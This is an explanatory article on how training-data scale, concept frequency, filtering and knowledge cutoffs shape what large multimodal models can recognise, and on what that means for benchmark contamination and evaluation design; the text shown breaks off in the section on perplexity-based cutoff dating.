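# Training data scale and knowledge cutoffs in large multimodal models, and what they mean for evaluation

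## How multimodal models are trained and dated

A large multimodal model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user can ask it to identify a bird in a photograph, for example, or to find the best month in a sales chart. The model learns to recognise things from its training data, which includes up to billions of image-text pairs, many of them copied from the public web, and a large body of plain text. Developers collect this data up to some date, and the released model doesn't change until they train it again. The size and make-up of the data therefore limit what the model can recognise, and the dates it covers limit which events the model can have learned about.

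Many tests are on the public web, where a developer's crawler (a program that downloads pages in bulk) may have collected them before training began. A model may therefore score well because it memorized the test, or score poorly only because the questions concern events too recent to be in its training data. To recognize these cases, a tester needs to know roughly how training works, which data each stage uses, and how much of this developers disclose.

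### Image-text pairs

An image-text pair is a training example made up of an image and text found or written for it. Most pairs come from web pages, where authors often add alt-text to images, a short description for people who use screen readers. A crawler can save the image and its alt-text together. A photograph with the alt-text "Golden Gate Bridge in morning fog" makes a useful pair because the text describes the image, whereas the same photograph with "IMG_4032" gives the model nothing to learn from. Developers call a corpus with many such mismatches noisy, and they filter it or have another model write better captions.

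The text in an image-text pair determines what a model can learn from it. A picture of a terrier captioned "our dog at the beach" can teach the model about dogs and beaches, but hardly anything about terriers. A corpus may therefore contain thousands of pictures of terriers and still leave the model unable to name one. The relevant measure is concept frequency, the number of pairs that both show and name the concept.

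### Two designs

In one common design the developer first trains a vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numerical vectors, by having it match images to texts. Suppose a batch holds N pairs. One network turns each image into a vector, a second network turns each text into a vector of the same length, and the training program computes a similarity s(i, j) between every image i and every text j. For image i the program then computes a loss:

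−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

The sum runs over all N texts in the batch, and τ is a positive number that sets how heavily the loss weights the wrong texts closest to the image. The loss is small when image i lies much closer to its own text than to the other N − 1. The program computes the same loss for each text against the images, then adjusts both networks to reduce the total. OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, is the best-known model of this type. An encoder trained this way is good at recognizing the differences that captions describe.

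The image encoder cannot write an answer, so the developer connects it to a language backbone, a language model already trained separately on text. A smaller set of new weights, called the adapter, connects the two. Some adapters convert the image vectors into a form that the backbone processes as if they were words. Others add cross-attention layers that let the backbone use the image vectors while it produces each word.

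In the other common design, the developer trains a single model on images and text together from an early stage, rather than joining finished parts. Pieces of each image are placed in the same sequence as the words around it, so the corpus can include whole web pages with their pictures in place, as well as separate image-text pairs. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, is consistent with this design, since it lists images, audio and video alongside web documents and code in one pre-training dataset.

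The joined design is harder to date than a single model. The encoder has one corpus, the backbone has another, and the pairs used to train the adapter may be a third. Each corpus has its own last date. A single model has fewer separable parts, but its corpus still mixes datasets from different years.

### Llama 3.2-Vision, stage by stage

Llama 3.2-Vision is a joined model that Meta released on 25 September 2024, in sizes of 11 billion and 90 billion parameters (adjustable weights). It is old by the standards of late 2026, but it remains a good example because Meta gave a number for the image data. The account of its training comes from Meta's announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), and from the model card, a technical description that Meta published with the weights.

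Meta started with the text-only model Llama 3.1 and a pre-trained image encoder. It added cross-attention layers between them and trained these first on a large, noisy collection of image-text pairs, then on a medium-sized collection chosen for quality and for the knowledge in its texts. While training these layers, Meta also updated the encoder but left the language model's weights unchanged, so that the text-only abilities would stay intact and developers could swap the new model in for Llama 3.1. When the image training ended, the language model therefore still retained whatever it had learned from its text corpus, including the text of any published test.

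The last stages, called post-training, turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. Meta used examples from public instruction datasets and more than 3 million synthetic ones. To make the synthetic examples, Meta had Llama 3.1 filter and extend questions and answers about images, and used a reward model (a network that scores answers) to rank the candidates. Meta then trained the model on preferences between answers, in several rounds. It also added safety data at this point, when a model mostly learns what to refuse.

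| Stage | Data that enters | GPU hours, 11B model | GPU hours, 90B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Large, noisy set of image-text pairs | 147,000 | 885,000 |
| Annealing (a finishing phase of pre-training) | Smaller set of higher-quality pairs | 98,000 | 885,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Public instruction datasets, synthetic examples, safety data | 896 | 3,072 |
| Preference training | Ranked or compared answers | 224 | 2,048 |

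Post-training took less than 0.5% of the computing time for either model. It deserves more attention than that share suggests because instruction datasets, like benchmarks, consist of questions about images paired with answers.

Meta puts the pre-training data at 6 billion pairs. This could be the number of unique pairs or the number processed during training, including repeats. In the second case, three passes through 2 billion unique pairs would also give 6 billion. Meta also doesn't say how the total is divided between the noisy set and the better one. NVIDIA's *llama-3.2-11b-vision-instruct*, a copy of the card for the company's own hosting service, adds two lines, for how the data was collected and how it was labelled, and both read "Unknown".

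The reported cutoff, the date a developer gives for the end of its training data, is December 2023. Meta applies this date only to the pre-training data. The fine-tuning examples include synthetic text that Llama 3.1 helped to write, and because Llama 3.1 came out only about two months before Llama 3.2, that text almost certainly dates from 2024, after the cutoff in the model card. It would add little knowledge of 2024, however, since it came from a model with older knowledge. Meta gives no date for the encoder's earlier corpus. A tester who wants the effective cutoff, the date up to which the model's knowledge of a given source matches that source, has to measure it.

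### What developers disclose now

Developers of the leading models now seldom publish how many pairs they trained on, and European law requires much of what they do publish. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers report sizes in bands, and the highest band for images is "more than 1 billion".

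OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts every kind of data in the top size band: more than 1 billion images, more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video. These bands have no upper limit, so Llama 3.2-Vision's corpus would probably fall in the same image band as one a hundred times its size. The form also counts images rather than image-text pairs, and a model learns much less about names from an image without useful text.

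OpenAI is more precise about dates. Its crawl ran from about March 2013 to May 2026, but some data arrived as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before the model went on the EU market. A tester who used the end of the crawl as the data cutoff would be wrong by more than two months. OpenAI says its statements on the types and quantities of data also apply to every later release of the model. It does not say this about the dates, so an updated version may have been trained on newer material.

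Google's form for the Gemini 3 Pro family is harder to use. Google enters the knowledge cutoff, January 2025, as both the latest date of data collection and the period of crawling. Yet it also reports training on synthetic data from Gemini 3 models, which reached the EU market only in November 2025, so some of the training data must be later than January 2025. Google probably uses "cutoff" to mean the end of the model's general knowledge of the world, which is reasonable to report but differs from the latest date of data collection.

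Google's open model Gemma 4 also has a January 2025 cutoff, although Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index dates the model's card to April 2026. NVIDIA's own card for Gemma 4 lists the size of its image data as "Undisclosed".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released that July, describes the training data as public web material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It gives a cutoff of May 2026 but no figures for the amount of data.

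*GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 of the European summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one but for which the lab could not find any. The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra gets C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 gets C and D+, and Gemini 3 Pro gets C+ and C. Smaller open projects, such as Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus, get the best grades. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 and can include fines, so the summaries may improve.

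Even a perfect summary would not give testers all the information they need. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the purpose of the duty to publish one as transparency that lets people exercise their rights, above all in copyright and data protection. For example, a photographer may want to know whether a developer used her pictures. The form accordingly has fields for licences, crawlers and opt-outs, but none for whether the developer searched the data for published tests.

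### Evaluations, and two questions about every test item

An evaluation gives a model a set of inputs and scores its outputs. A capability test scores how well the model does a task, such as reading a chart. A benchmark is a capability test that many developers use to compare results. Safety tests need a finer distinction because a model may be safe for different reasons.

A refusal test measures how often a model declines harmful requests or handles them safely. It also needs a set of harmless requests, or a model that refused everything would get the best score. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports how often the model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it needlessly refuses benign ones. A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could seriously help someone cause harm. One of Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concerns whether a model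 could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

The two kinds of test can produce opposite results for the same model. For online influence campaigns, Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version of Opus 5, one without safeguards, and found it well below the ability to run an operation by itself. The finished model refused the same tasks. Had Anthropic tested only the finished model, it could not have told from the refusals whether the model was able to do the tasks. Meta relied partly on earlier tests of Llama 3.1 to assess Llama 3.2-Vision. It had already tested whether Llama 3.1 could help with chemical and biological weapons, so it ran some further evaluations on the vision models and judged it unlikely that image understanding had raised their scientific capability. For cyberattacks, Meta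 used the Llama 3.1 results alone because it considered vision to have little to do with hacking.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in a model's training data. The parts of a multimodal item can enter that data separately. For example, the encoder's corpus may contain the image, while the backbone's text corpus contains the question and its answer. A developer who searched only the pairs used to train the adapter would miss both.

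Meta's own benchmark results show how little a reader can often tell about training data. Of the seven benchmarks Meta reports for the base models, it marks DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, and InfographicsQA as "unseen", but it does not define the word. Presumably training left out the material that comes with those two datasets, but then it is unclear what was included from the other five. After instruction tuning, the 11B model's DocVQA score is 88.4, up from 62.3, and the "unseen" label is gone. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different portions of the dataset and a tuned model answers in the expected format more reliably. Practice on DocVQA's published training questions might also account for some of the gain. That would not be contamination if the test questions were left out of training, but it would make 88.4 a poor guide to how the model handles unfamiliar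 kinds of documents.

For any test item, it therefore matters both whether the model could have learned what the item requires and whether it could have seen the item itself.

Llama 3.2-Vision's pre-training data ended in December 2023. If the model is shown a photograph of a medal ceremony at the Paris Olympics of summer 2024 and asked who won, a wrong answer reveals almost nothing about its visual ability, because it had no fair chance to learn the result. A correct answer about a page from a public benchmark that had been online for years is ambiguous, because the model may well have learned to read such pages, but that exact page could also have been in its training data. A clean test of chart reading could use a new chart drawn today from invented figures, since training data from 2023 could teach the model to read charts but can't contain the answer.

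Safety tests need the same care. If a developer's safety training data included the requests in a refusal test, a perfect score may show only that the model has learned to decline those requests. A user who rephrases one of them or puts it in an image may still get an answer.

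## What more image-text pairs teach a model

A larger corpus has more pairs that show and name almost any given thing, but the added pairs help much more with things that are rare in the data. A model that has learned from a million captioned photos of dogs gains little from another million. The same growth in the corpus can determine whether the model learns anything about a rare bird, or anything from captions in a language that few web pages use.

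### The power law

Researchers often describe the effect of data on error with a power law:

f(x) = αx^(−c) + ε

Here x is the amount of training data and f(x) is the error rate, the percentage of test items the model gets wrong. The last term, ε, is the error that would remain with unlimited data, for instance because some test labels are wrong or the model is too small. The other term, αx^(−c), is the error that more data can still remove. The constant α sets how large this term is, and the exponent c sets how fast it shrinks as x grows. A tenfold increase in x multiplies the term by 10^(−c), which is about 0.32 when c is 0.5.

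Suppose that c is 0.5, ε is 20% and the removable error is 10 points, for a total of 30%. Ten times the data would cut the removable error to 3.2 points and the total to 23.2%. A second tenfold increase would take ten times as many new pairs as the first but cut the total only to 21%.

The x in the formula can count either unique pairs or all pairs seen, including repeats. Reusing a corpus is much easier than finding new pairs, so it matters whether repeats work as well as new pairs.

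### One hundred billion pairs

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They collected 100 billion unique image-text pairs from the web, about ten times as many as any previously reported corpus. They then drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs, so the three corpora differ only in size. They removed harmful images, personal information and images from more than 90 common tests, but did not filter for quality or language.

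The researchers trained vision encoders of three sizes on each corpus, using a matching method close to CLIP's. Every fully trained model had processed 100 billion pairs, which meant 100 passes through the smallest corpus or one pass through the largest. Models of the same size used the same amount of compute on every corpus, so apart from chance, any difference in their scores comes from the number of unique pairs.

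Some of the tests are long-established. In ImageNet, the model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories by picking the category name whose vector is closest to the image's. In COCO Captions, it has to find the right caption for an image. Wang and colleagues call these tests Western-centric and contrast them with tests of cultural diversity, such as Dollar Street, which has photographs of household items from around the world. In Dollar Street's geolocation version, the model has to identify where a photograph was taken, given ten labelled examples from each place. GeoDE is a similar collection of photographs of everyday objects from six world regions.

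The table gives error rates in percent for the largest encoder, which has about 600 million parameters. The last column is the ε that Wang and colleagues fitted for the 10-billion corpus.

| Test | 1 billion unique pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion | Fitted limit, 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 | 24.5 |
| COCO, image to caption | 48.6 | 42.0 | 42.5 | 40.3 |
| Dollar Street, geolocation | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 | 56.4 |
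| GeoDE, country | 56.9 | 50.2 | 47.6 | 49.4 |

Increasing the training data from 1 billion to 10 billion pairs helped on all four. Increasing it from 10 billion to 100 billion cut the ImageNet error by only 0.7 points but the Dollar Street error by 5.4 points. The average error stayed at 24.5% across all 15 standard tests but fell from 41.8% to 39.5% across the six cultural tests.

Wang and colleagues used Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences tend to go in one direction. For the standard tests, the p-value was 0.9, so differences like these would be common if the extra pairs had no effect. For the cultural tests, it was 0.002.

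The fitted limits help to separate new pairs from repeats. For each corpus, Wang and colleagues measured the error at nine points during training and fitted the power law with x as pairs seen, so ε estimates the error after unlimited passes over that corpus. On ImageNet the limit for 10 billion pairs is 24.5%, slightly better than the 24.9% that the 100-billion model reached. Patience with the smaller corpus might do as well. On Dollar Street the limit is 56.4%, and the 100-billion model had already got down to 53.7%. If the fit is right, no number of further passes over the 10 billion pairs would close that gap. (Nine points are not many for fitting a limit, and on the standard tests the limits for the two larger corpora did not differ significantly, with a p-value of 0.09.)

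Wang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a test's starting error and its gain, so higher starting errors don't seem to explain much of the larger improvement on cultural tests. For example, the error for finding the COCO image that matches a caption started at 60.3%, above the Dollar Street figure, but fell by just one point. The cultural gains were also uneven. When the task was to name the Dollar Street objects rather than locate them, the error fell only from 48.6% to 47.4%.

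### A rare language, worked through

Telugu, a language of southern India, makes up 0.036% of the corpus, according to the web pages' language tags. The 1-billion sample therefore has about 360,000 Telugu pairs, the 10-billion sample about 3.6 million and the full corpus about 36 million. But each model processed roughly 36 million Telugu pairs in training, counting repeats, because Telugu's share was the same in every corpus. The model trained on the smallest corpus processed each of its 360,000 Telugu pairs about 100 times.

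Wang and colleagues tested how well the models handle different languages with Crossmodal-3600, a set of 3,600 images with captions that people wrote in 36 languages. Given an image, the model has to pick out its caption. In Telugu, the largest encoder picked the right caption for 3.6% of images after training on the 1-billion corpus, 26.9% after the 10-billion corpus and 34.7% after the full one.

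Repeating the smallest corpus did not improve accuracy, which was 3.8% after 3 billion pairs seen and 3.6% after 100 billion. Repeating the 10-billion-pair corpus did help, raising accuracy from 16.2% after one pass to 26.9% after ten. New pairs helped more, with accuracy rising from 17.5% to 34.7% over the same stretch of training for the model that never repeated a pair.

| Language | Share of corpus | Unique pairs in 1 billion | Unique pairs in 100 billion | Accuracy, 1 billion | Accuracy, 10 billion | Accuracy, 100 billion |
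|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maori | 0.001% | 10,000 | 1 million | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Telugu | 0.036% | 360,000 | 36 million | 3.6% | 26.9% | 34.7% |
| Swahili | 0.046% | 460,000 | 46 million | 11.1% | 23.1% | 25.9% |
| Bengali | 0.113% | 1.1 million | 113 million | 11.8% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Hebrew | 0.240% | 2.4 million | 240 million | 48.0% | 66.1% | 69.2% |
| English | 35.353% | 354 million | 35 billion | 46.8% | 48.6% | 50.4% |

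Scores can't be compared across languages, because the captions differ and some sets are vaguer than others. A higher score in Hebrew than in English surely doesn't mean the model knows Hebrew better. Within each language, though, the effect of more data can be compared. A hundredfold increase in unique pairs added 31 points in Telugu but less than 4 in English. It added nothing in Maori, where even a million pairs were apparently too few.

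Wang and colleagues also repeated pairs in seven rare languages, including Telugu, until each language made up 1% of training. For the middle-sized encoder on the 1-billion corpus, this raised Telugu accuracy from 3.9% to 19.0% without any new Telugu pairs. Repetition can therefore help in some cases, probably here because the matching method compares texts only within a batch. A batch held about 32,000 pairs, so at the natural share only about a dozen were in Telugu, and a model could do well by recognizing the language without learning what the text said. At 1%, a batch would have more than 300 Telugu pairs. On the full corpus, the same change raised Telugu accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.7%, and it lowered accuracy in the well-covered languages by a fraction of a point on average.

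### What a hundred times more data left unchanged

More pairs did not alter the models' associations with gender. Given a random ImageNet image and the labels "Male" and "Female", the largest encoder assigned "Male" 86.8% of the time after training on 1 billion unique pairs and 86.6% after 100 billion. Its tendency to link men and women with different occupations, such as manager and secretary, did not shrink either. This is expected when the training sets are random samples of a single corpus, because these associations depend on the proportions of examples, which stay the same as the sample grows.

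Wang and colleagues report that the larger corpus narrowed gaps in accuracy between groups, but the evidence is thin. For the largest encoder, the gap in GeoDE accuracy between world regions fell from 3.0 to 2.7 points. The gap between the richest and poorest homes in Dollar Street fell from 33.0 to 32.1, and for the middle-sized encoder it grew slightly.

More importantly for large multimodal models, all these results come from encoders working alone. Wang and colleagues also connected the middle-sized encoders to a language backbone, following the recipe of Google's PaliGemma, and tuned the combined model on a few dozen tasks such as captioning and reading documents. With the encoder's weights frozen, the average scores were 75.1 for the 1-billion corpus, 73.7 for 10 billion and 75.3 for 100 billion. When the encoder was trained too, they were 73.6, 72.7 and 73.9. The scores show no consistent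 gain from more data, and the dip at 10 billion suggests that chance alone moves these averages by about a point.

These results leave open whether a generative model keeps the extra knowledge its encoder gained about rare things. Each model was tuned on examples of the task it was then tested on, which could make up for a weaker encoder, and none of the tasks resembled the Dollar Street or landmark tests. The closest was captioning in 36 languages, where the score stayed at about 38, but that score is again an average in which the rare languages count for little.

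### Concept frequency

The pattern for languages should also hold for the things in pictures. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often concepts occur in five training corpora and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Ten of the models match images to text, as CLIP does, and the other 24 generate images from text.

The researchers took 4,029 concepts from 27 existing tests, using class names such as "goldfish" and nouns from captions and prompts. To find a concept in captions, they reduced the words to dictionary form and indexed the captions by word. If a concept had several words, a caption had to contain all of them. To find it in images, they ran an automatic tagger called RAM++, which marks the listed concepts that an image shows. A concept's frequency is the number of image-text pairs in which both searches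 found it.

Searching only captions or only images would have been less reliable, because the two often don't match. In LAION-400M, an open corpus of web images with their alt-text, the image and caption shared no listed concept in about 5% of pairs. In a corpus from the photo site Flickr, the figure was 36%.

Across model types and corpora, Udandarao and colleagues found that performance rises in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of frequency. For classification this means

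accuracy ≈ a + b·log₁₀(n)

where n is the number of pairs for the concept, and a and b are constants for a given model and test. Every tenfold increase in n adds the same b points. If b were 10 and the model recognized a concept with 1,000 pairs 40% of the time, the concept would need 10,000 pairs to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 60%. There is nothing special about the factor of ten. On the same line a doubling adds about 3 points each time. The finding is that equal gains require multiplying the examples, and since most concepts are rare on the web (over two-thirds of those studied had almost negligible frequencies), most of them sit at the bottom of the line.

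Udandarao and colleagues' formula compares many concepts within the same corpus, whereas the power law, which is easy to confuse with it, describes how one model's error changes as its data grows. Their straight line must eventually flatten because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and they noticed a slight dip among the most frequent concepts in some of their plots. Wang and colleagues also found that gains shrank as data grew. Telugu results improved by 23 points with the first tenfold increase in unique pairs and by 8 with the next, while results on ImageNet, whose categories are mostly familiar, improved by less than 1 point with the last. The line probably describes the middle range of frequencies fairly well and the top poorly.

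Rare concepts may be harder for reasons unrelated to their frequency. A wormsnake, for example, looks much like other small brown snakes, however many pictures of it a corpus contains. Testing whether frequency matters requires changing it and training again. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) reports such an experiment on LAION-400M, with a sampling method that makes rare concepts a larger part of training. At 1.28 billion pairs seen, the resulting model did better on ImageNet classes of every frequency than a model trained on a random selection of the same size. It also beat a model with twice as many pairs seen on the rare classes, while losing a negligible amount on the common ones. Together with the Telugu result, this is good evidence that higher frequency in training itself improves accuracy.

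All of these experiments use models whose training data researchers can search. Outsiders can't search the training data of the leading commercial models, so the evidence for those models is less direct. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) compares accuracy on each emotion with how common the emotion's name is in written language. The two were significantly correlated for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and for the open model Qwen2.5-VL, in both English and Chinese. However, word frequency is only a stand-in for concept frequency, and a rarer word may name an expression that people also find hard to read.

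### Similar images and similar styles

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether large corpora help mainly because they contain pictures very like the ones in the tests. They removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test images from a 200-million-pair version of LAION. Accuracy fell substantially, but it still rose with concept frequency in the same way.

They borrowed the removal method from *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023). One of that paper's tests was ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the ImageNet categories. A CLIP model classified 35% of the sketches correctly when LAION had nothing similar to them, and up to 69% when it had a duplicate. To see how much of the model's ability depended on such matches, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed every training image that was closer to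 a test sketch than any ImageNet photograph is, 8.3 million of about 200 million images. A model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches instead of 50.2%, a relative drop of 10.8%. On ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and other renditions, the same procedure led to a relative drop of 4.8%.

These losses are small. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on photographs, would score about 14% on the sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore concluded that most of CLIP's ability to handle unfamiliar kinds of image comes from the scale and diversity of its training data rather than from close matches to the test images.

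A year later, some of the same researchers found a major flaw in that argument (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). The cleaned corpus still contained at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions, which were no longer near copies of test images but could still teach a model what drawings look like. The team therefore labelled thousands of images by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, and used it to assemble 57 million pairs containing only photographs. The table gives the accuracy of CLIP models trained on that corpus and on two others of the same size.

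| Training corpus, 57 million pairs | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Models trained without any renditions were about 40% as accurate as the comparison model on most rendition tests. That ratio hardly changed as the corpus grew from 4 million to 57 million pairs, which suggests that more photographs alone would not close the gap. Still, models that started with more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

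The two experiments are compatible. If a developer removes only the sketches of zebras, the model can still learn about zebras from photographs and about sketches from drawings of horses, but if the developer removes all drawings, the model has no examples of that style to learn from. Concept frequency is therefore an incomplete measure of what a model could have learned, because the frequency of each image style matters too. A tester who counts only the pairs that name zebras will overestimate how well the model handles a zebra drawn in a style that the corpus lacks.

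### What captions leave out

Some information is scarce in image-text pairs because people have no reason to write it down. Someone who posts a picture of a cat and a dog will rarely mention which is on the left. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched training corpora for words that express position, number, negation and time, then checked samples by hand to see whether the words described the image. They estimate that in LAION's 2-billion-pair corpus, 0.1% of captions describe a spatial relation, 0.1% a negation, 0.2% a relation in time and 1.7% a count. For comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black".

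The open models tested scored on average 54 points below people on multiple-choice and counting tests of these four skills, except for models whose developers had trained them on data that calls for the skills. Larger corpora, larger models and added captions translated from other languages did not close the gap.

Frequency alone can't explain this failure. A tenth of a percent of 2 billion captions is 2 million, which would be plenty for most animals. Kamath and colleagues attribute the failure to words like "before" having no constant appearance. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, but the moments before a game and before an exam look nothing alike. A model would need far more examples, or better ones. Better ones seem to work. When annotators were asked to include such details, they did, and tuning a model on their captions improved its reasoning. The failure therefore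 comes from ordinary web captions and is weak evidence about a current model whose developer has bought or generated more explicit ones.

### What quality filters remove

Developers rarely train on raw web pairs. A common filter uses an existing CLIP model to score how well each image matches its text, and keeps the pairs with high scores. It rightly discards a photograph labelled "IMG_4032". But it may also discard a correct caption for a festival or a dish that the CLIP model never learned, because the model gives that pair a low score.

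Wang and colleagues tested this with three English corpora of 5 billion pairs each. One was random, one was filtered by CLIP, and one was filtered by a classifier they had trained on web data. They compared medium-sized encoders after training on 30 billion pairs, counting repeats. Compared with the random corpus, the CLIP filter reduced the average error on standard tests from 23.2% to 22.1%, but raised it on cultural tests from 49.5% to 55.0%. Error on Dollar Street geolocation rose from 72.5% to 82.8%. Their own classifier raised the average error on the cultural tests to 61.8% and brought no benefit on the standard ones. The CLIP filter's one social advantage was a weaker gender preference on random images.

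Keeping only English pairs appears to have hurt performance as much as the CLIP filter did. The same encoder, trained on 1 billion unfiltered pairs in all languages, had a Dollar Street error of 64.1% after 33 billion training pairs, counting repeats. That is more than 8 points lower than its error with the random English corpus, which had five times as many unique pairs.

A filter does not have to work this way. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) describes a method that selects training examples by how much the image contributes to the answer. From LLaVA-665K, a set of about 665,000 instruction examples, it kept 63.0% of the examples with the most common object categories and 66.1% of those with the rarest. But the categories came from COCO, which lists everyday things such as chairs and toasters. Being rare on that list is very different from being rare on the web, so the result does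 not show whether the method would keep examples of something like a wormsnake.

### Better scores from the same amount of data

Filtering is one part of curation, which also includes removing duplicates, changing the mix and adding synthetic examples. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (DatologyAI team, 2026) measures how much these steps together can raise a generative model's scores. DatologyAI is a data-curation company, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The team trained one set of models on about 10 million single-image examples from MAmmoTH-VL, an open instruction dataset, and another set on a curated version of those examples. Both sets used the same architecture, training method and number of training tokens. At 2 billion parameters, curation raised the average over 20 public benchmarks by 11.7 points, from 53.8% to 65.5%. The gain was 13.0 points at 1 billion parameters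 and 14.0 at 4 billion.

Much of this gain comes from one skill, grounding, which is the ability to point to the part of an image that a phrase describes. On DatBench, the company's own collection of tests, the grounding score rose by 57.1 points, while the average score for the other eight skills rose by 5.6.

DatologyAI's team also separated the benchmarks that had guided its curation from those that had not. On the 11 that had guided it, the average gain was 15.4 points, or 4.8 without the four grounding tests. The other nine all improved, by an average of 7.2 points. This figure is more convincing because the team had not generated data to suit those tests. One of the nine requires a model to name the brand of a product in a photograph, the kind of specific knowledge that depends on rare pairs. Accuracy on that test rose from 31.5% to 36.7%.

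This doesn't prove that 10 million good examples can replace billions of ordinary ones. Some of the curated examples were synthetic and may contain knowledge from the models that generated them. More importantly, every model in the comparison started with a pretrained language backbone and SigLIP2, a vision encoder that Google had already trained on web-scale data. Curation changed how well the models could use what those parts had learned, but it could not have introduced a model to most of the world's plants or buildings.

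### Why averages hide rare concepts

An average score depends mostly on the most common kinds of test item. If 5% of a test's items concern rare things and accuracy on them falls from 60% to 20%, the average drops by only 2 points, which a small improvement on the other 95% would hide. A developer who judged the CLIP filter by standard tests alone would have adopted it without noticing the 10-point drop on Dollar Street.

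Udandarao and colleagues built a test to expose the difference, called "Let It Wag!" after the long tail of rare concepts. They picked 290 of the least frequent concepts in their corpora, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and collected and hand-checked 130,000 images. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. The gap was smaller for the more capable models. Among these, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts, so the gap may well be smaller in the best models of 2026. But this relation differed between groups of models, and the researchers could not have found it from ImageNet scores alone.

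The remedy is to sort test items by concept frequency and report a score for each band, as *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling* does with 25 groups of 40 ImageNet classes. If a developer publishes nothing about its corpus, a tester may still be able to estimate roughly which concepts are rare in it by counting them in an open corpus such as LAION. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies in different web corpora are strongly correlated, with coefficients between 0.63 and 0.97, despite large differences in size and collection method. The estimate will be least accurate where the developer has filtered heavily or added synthetic data.

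## What a knowledge cutoff is and how it is measured

Developers use "knowledge cutoff" for several different dates, which can be months apart for the same model. Testers need one of these dates to judge whether a model could have learned about an event, and a different one to judge whether its training data could include a particular test item.

### Four dates behind one term

A model's last training date is when the developer collected its newest data of any kind. The reported cutoff, which the developer publishes, is often earlier. Some developers also give a date through which they consider the model's knowledge reliable. The effective cutoff is measured by testing the model, and it can differ between data sources. For example, a model may know the 2019 version of Wikipedia best and know stock prices only up to 2021.

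Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* defines a model's reliable knowledge cutoff as the date through which its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and its training data cutoff as the end of the broader range of data used to train it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reliable knowledge cutoff is January 2025 and the training data cutoff is July 2025.

Even Anthropic sometimes mixes the two. In April 2026, its *Models overview* gave August 2025 as the reliable date for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and January 2026 as its training date. But the help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* describes Sonnet 4.6 as trained on data up until August 2025. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same page gives July 2025, which is that model's training date. Comparing the two models from the help page would therefore mean comparing a reliable date with a training date. By October 2026, *Models overview*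 listed only one date, June 2026, for every current model and referred readers to another page for the separate cutoffs.

A model's last training date can be close to its release. Anthropic reports a May 2026 cutoff for Claude Opus 5, but its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) states that the company's crawler ran until July 2026, the month the model came out. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's developer documentation for the model, gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026. OpenAI also says it collected some of Astra's data no later than 6 August, so some of the data may be more than three months newer than the cutoff.

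A single reported date can also hide differences between subjects. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, the date for the whole Gemini 3 family. Google probably updated an older model with newer material on only some subjects.

A tester should use the last training date to rule out contamination. A photograph posted in June 2026 is newer than Astra's reported cutoff, yet it could be in its training data. To judge whether a model had a fair chance to learn something, the tester needs the effective cutoff for that kind of knowledge.

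### Dating a source by how well the model predicts it

The term "effective cutoff" comes from Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, who defined it as the date of the version of a source that best matches the model. Their method rests on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens w₁ to w_N,

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ]

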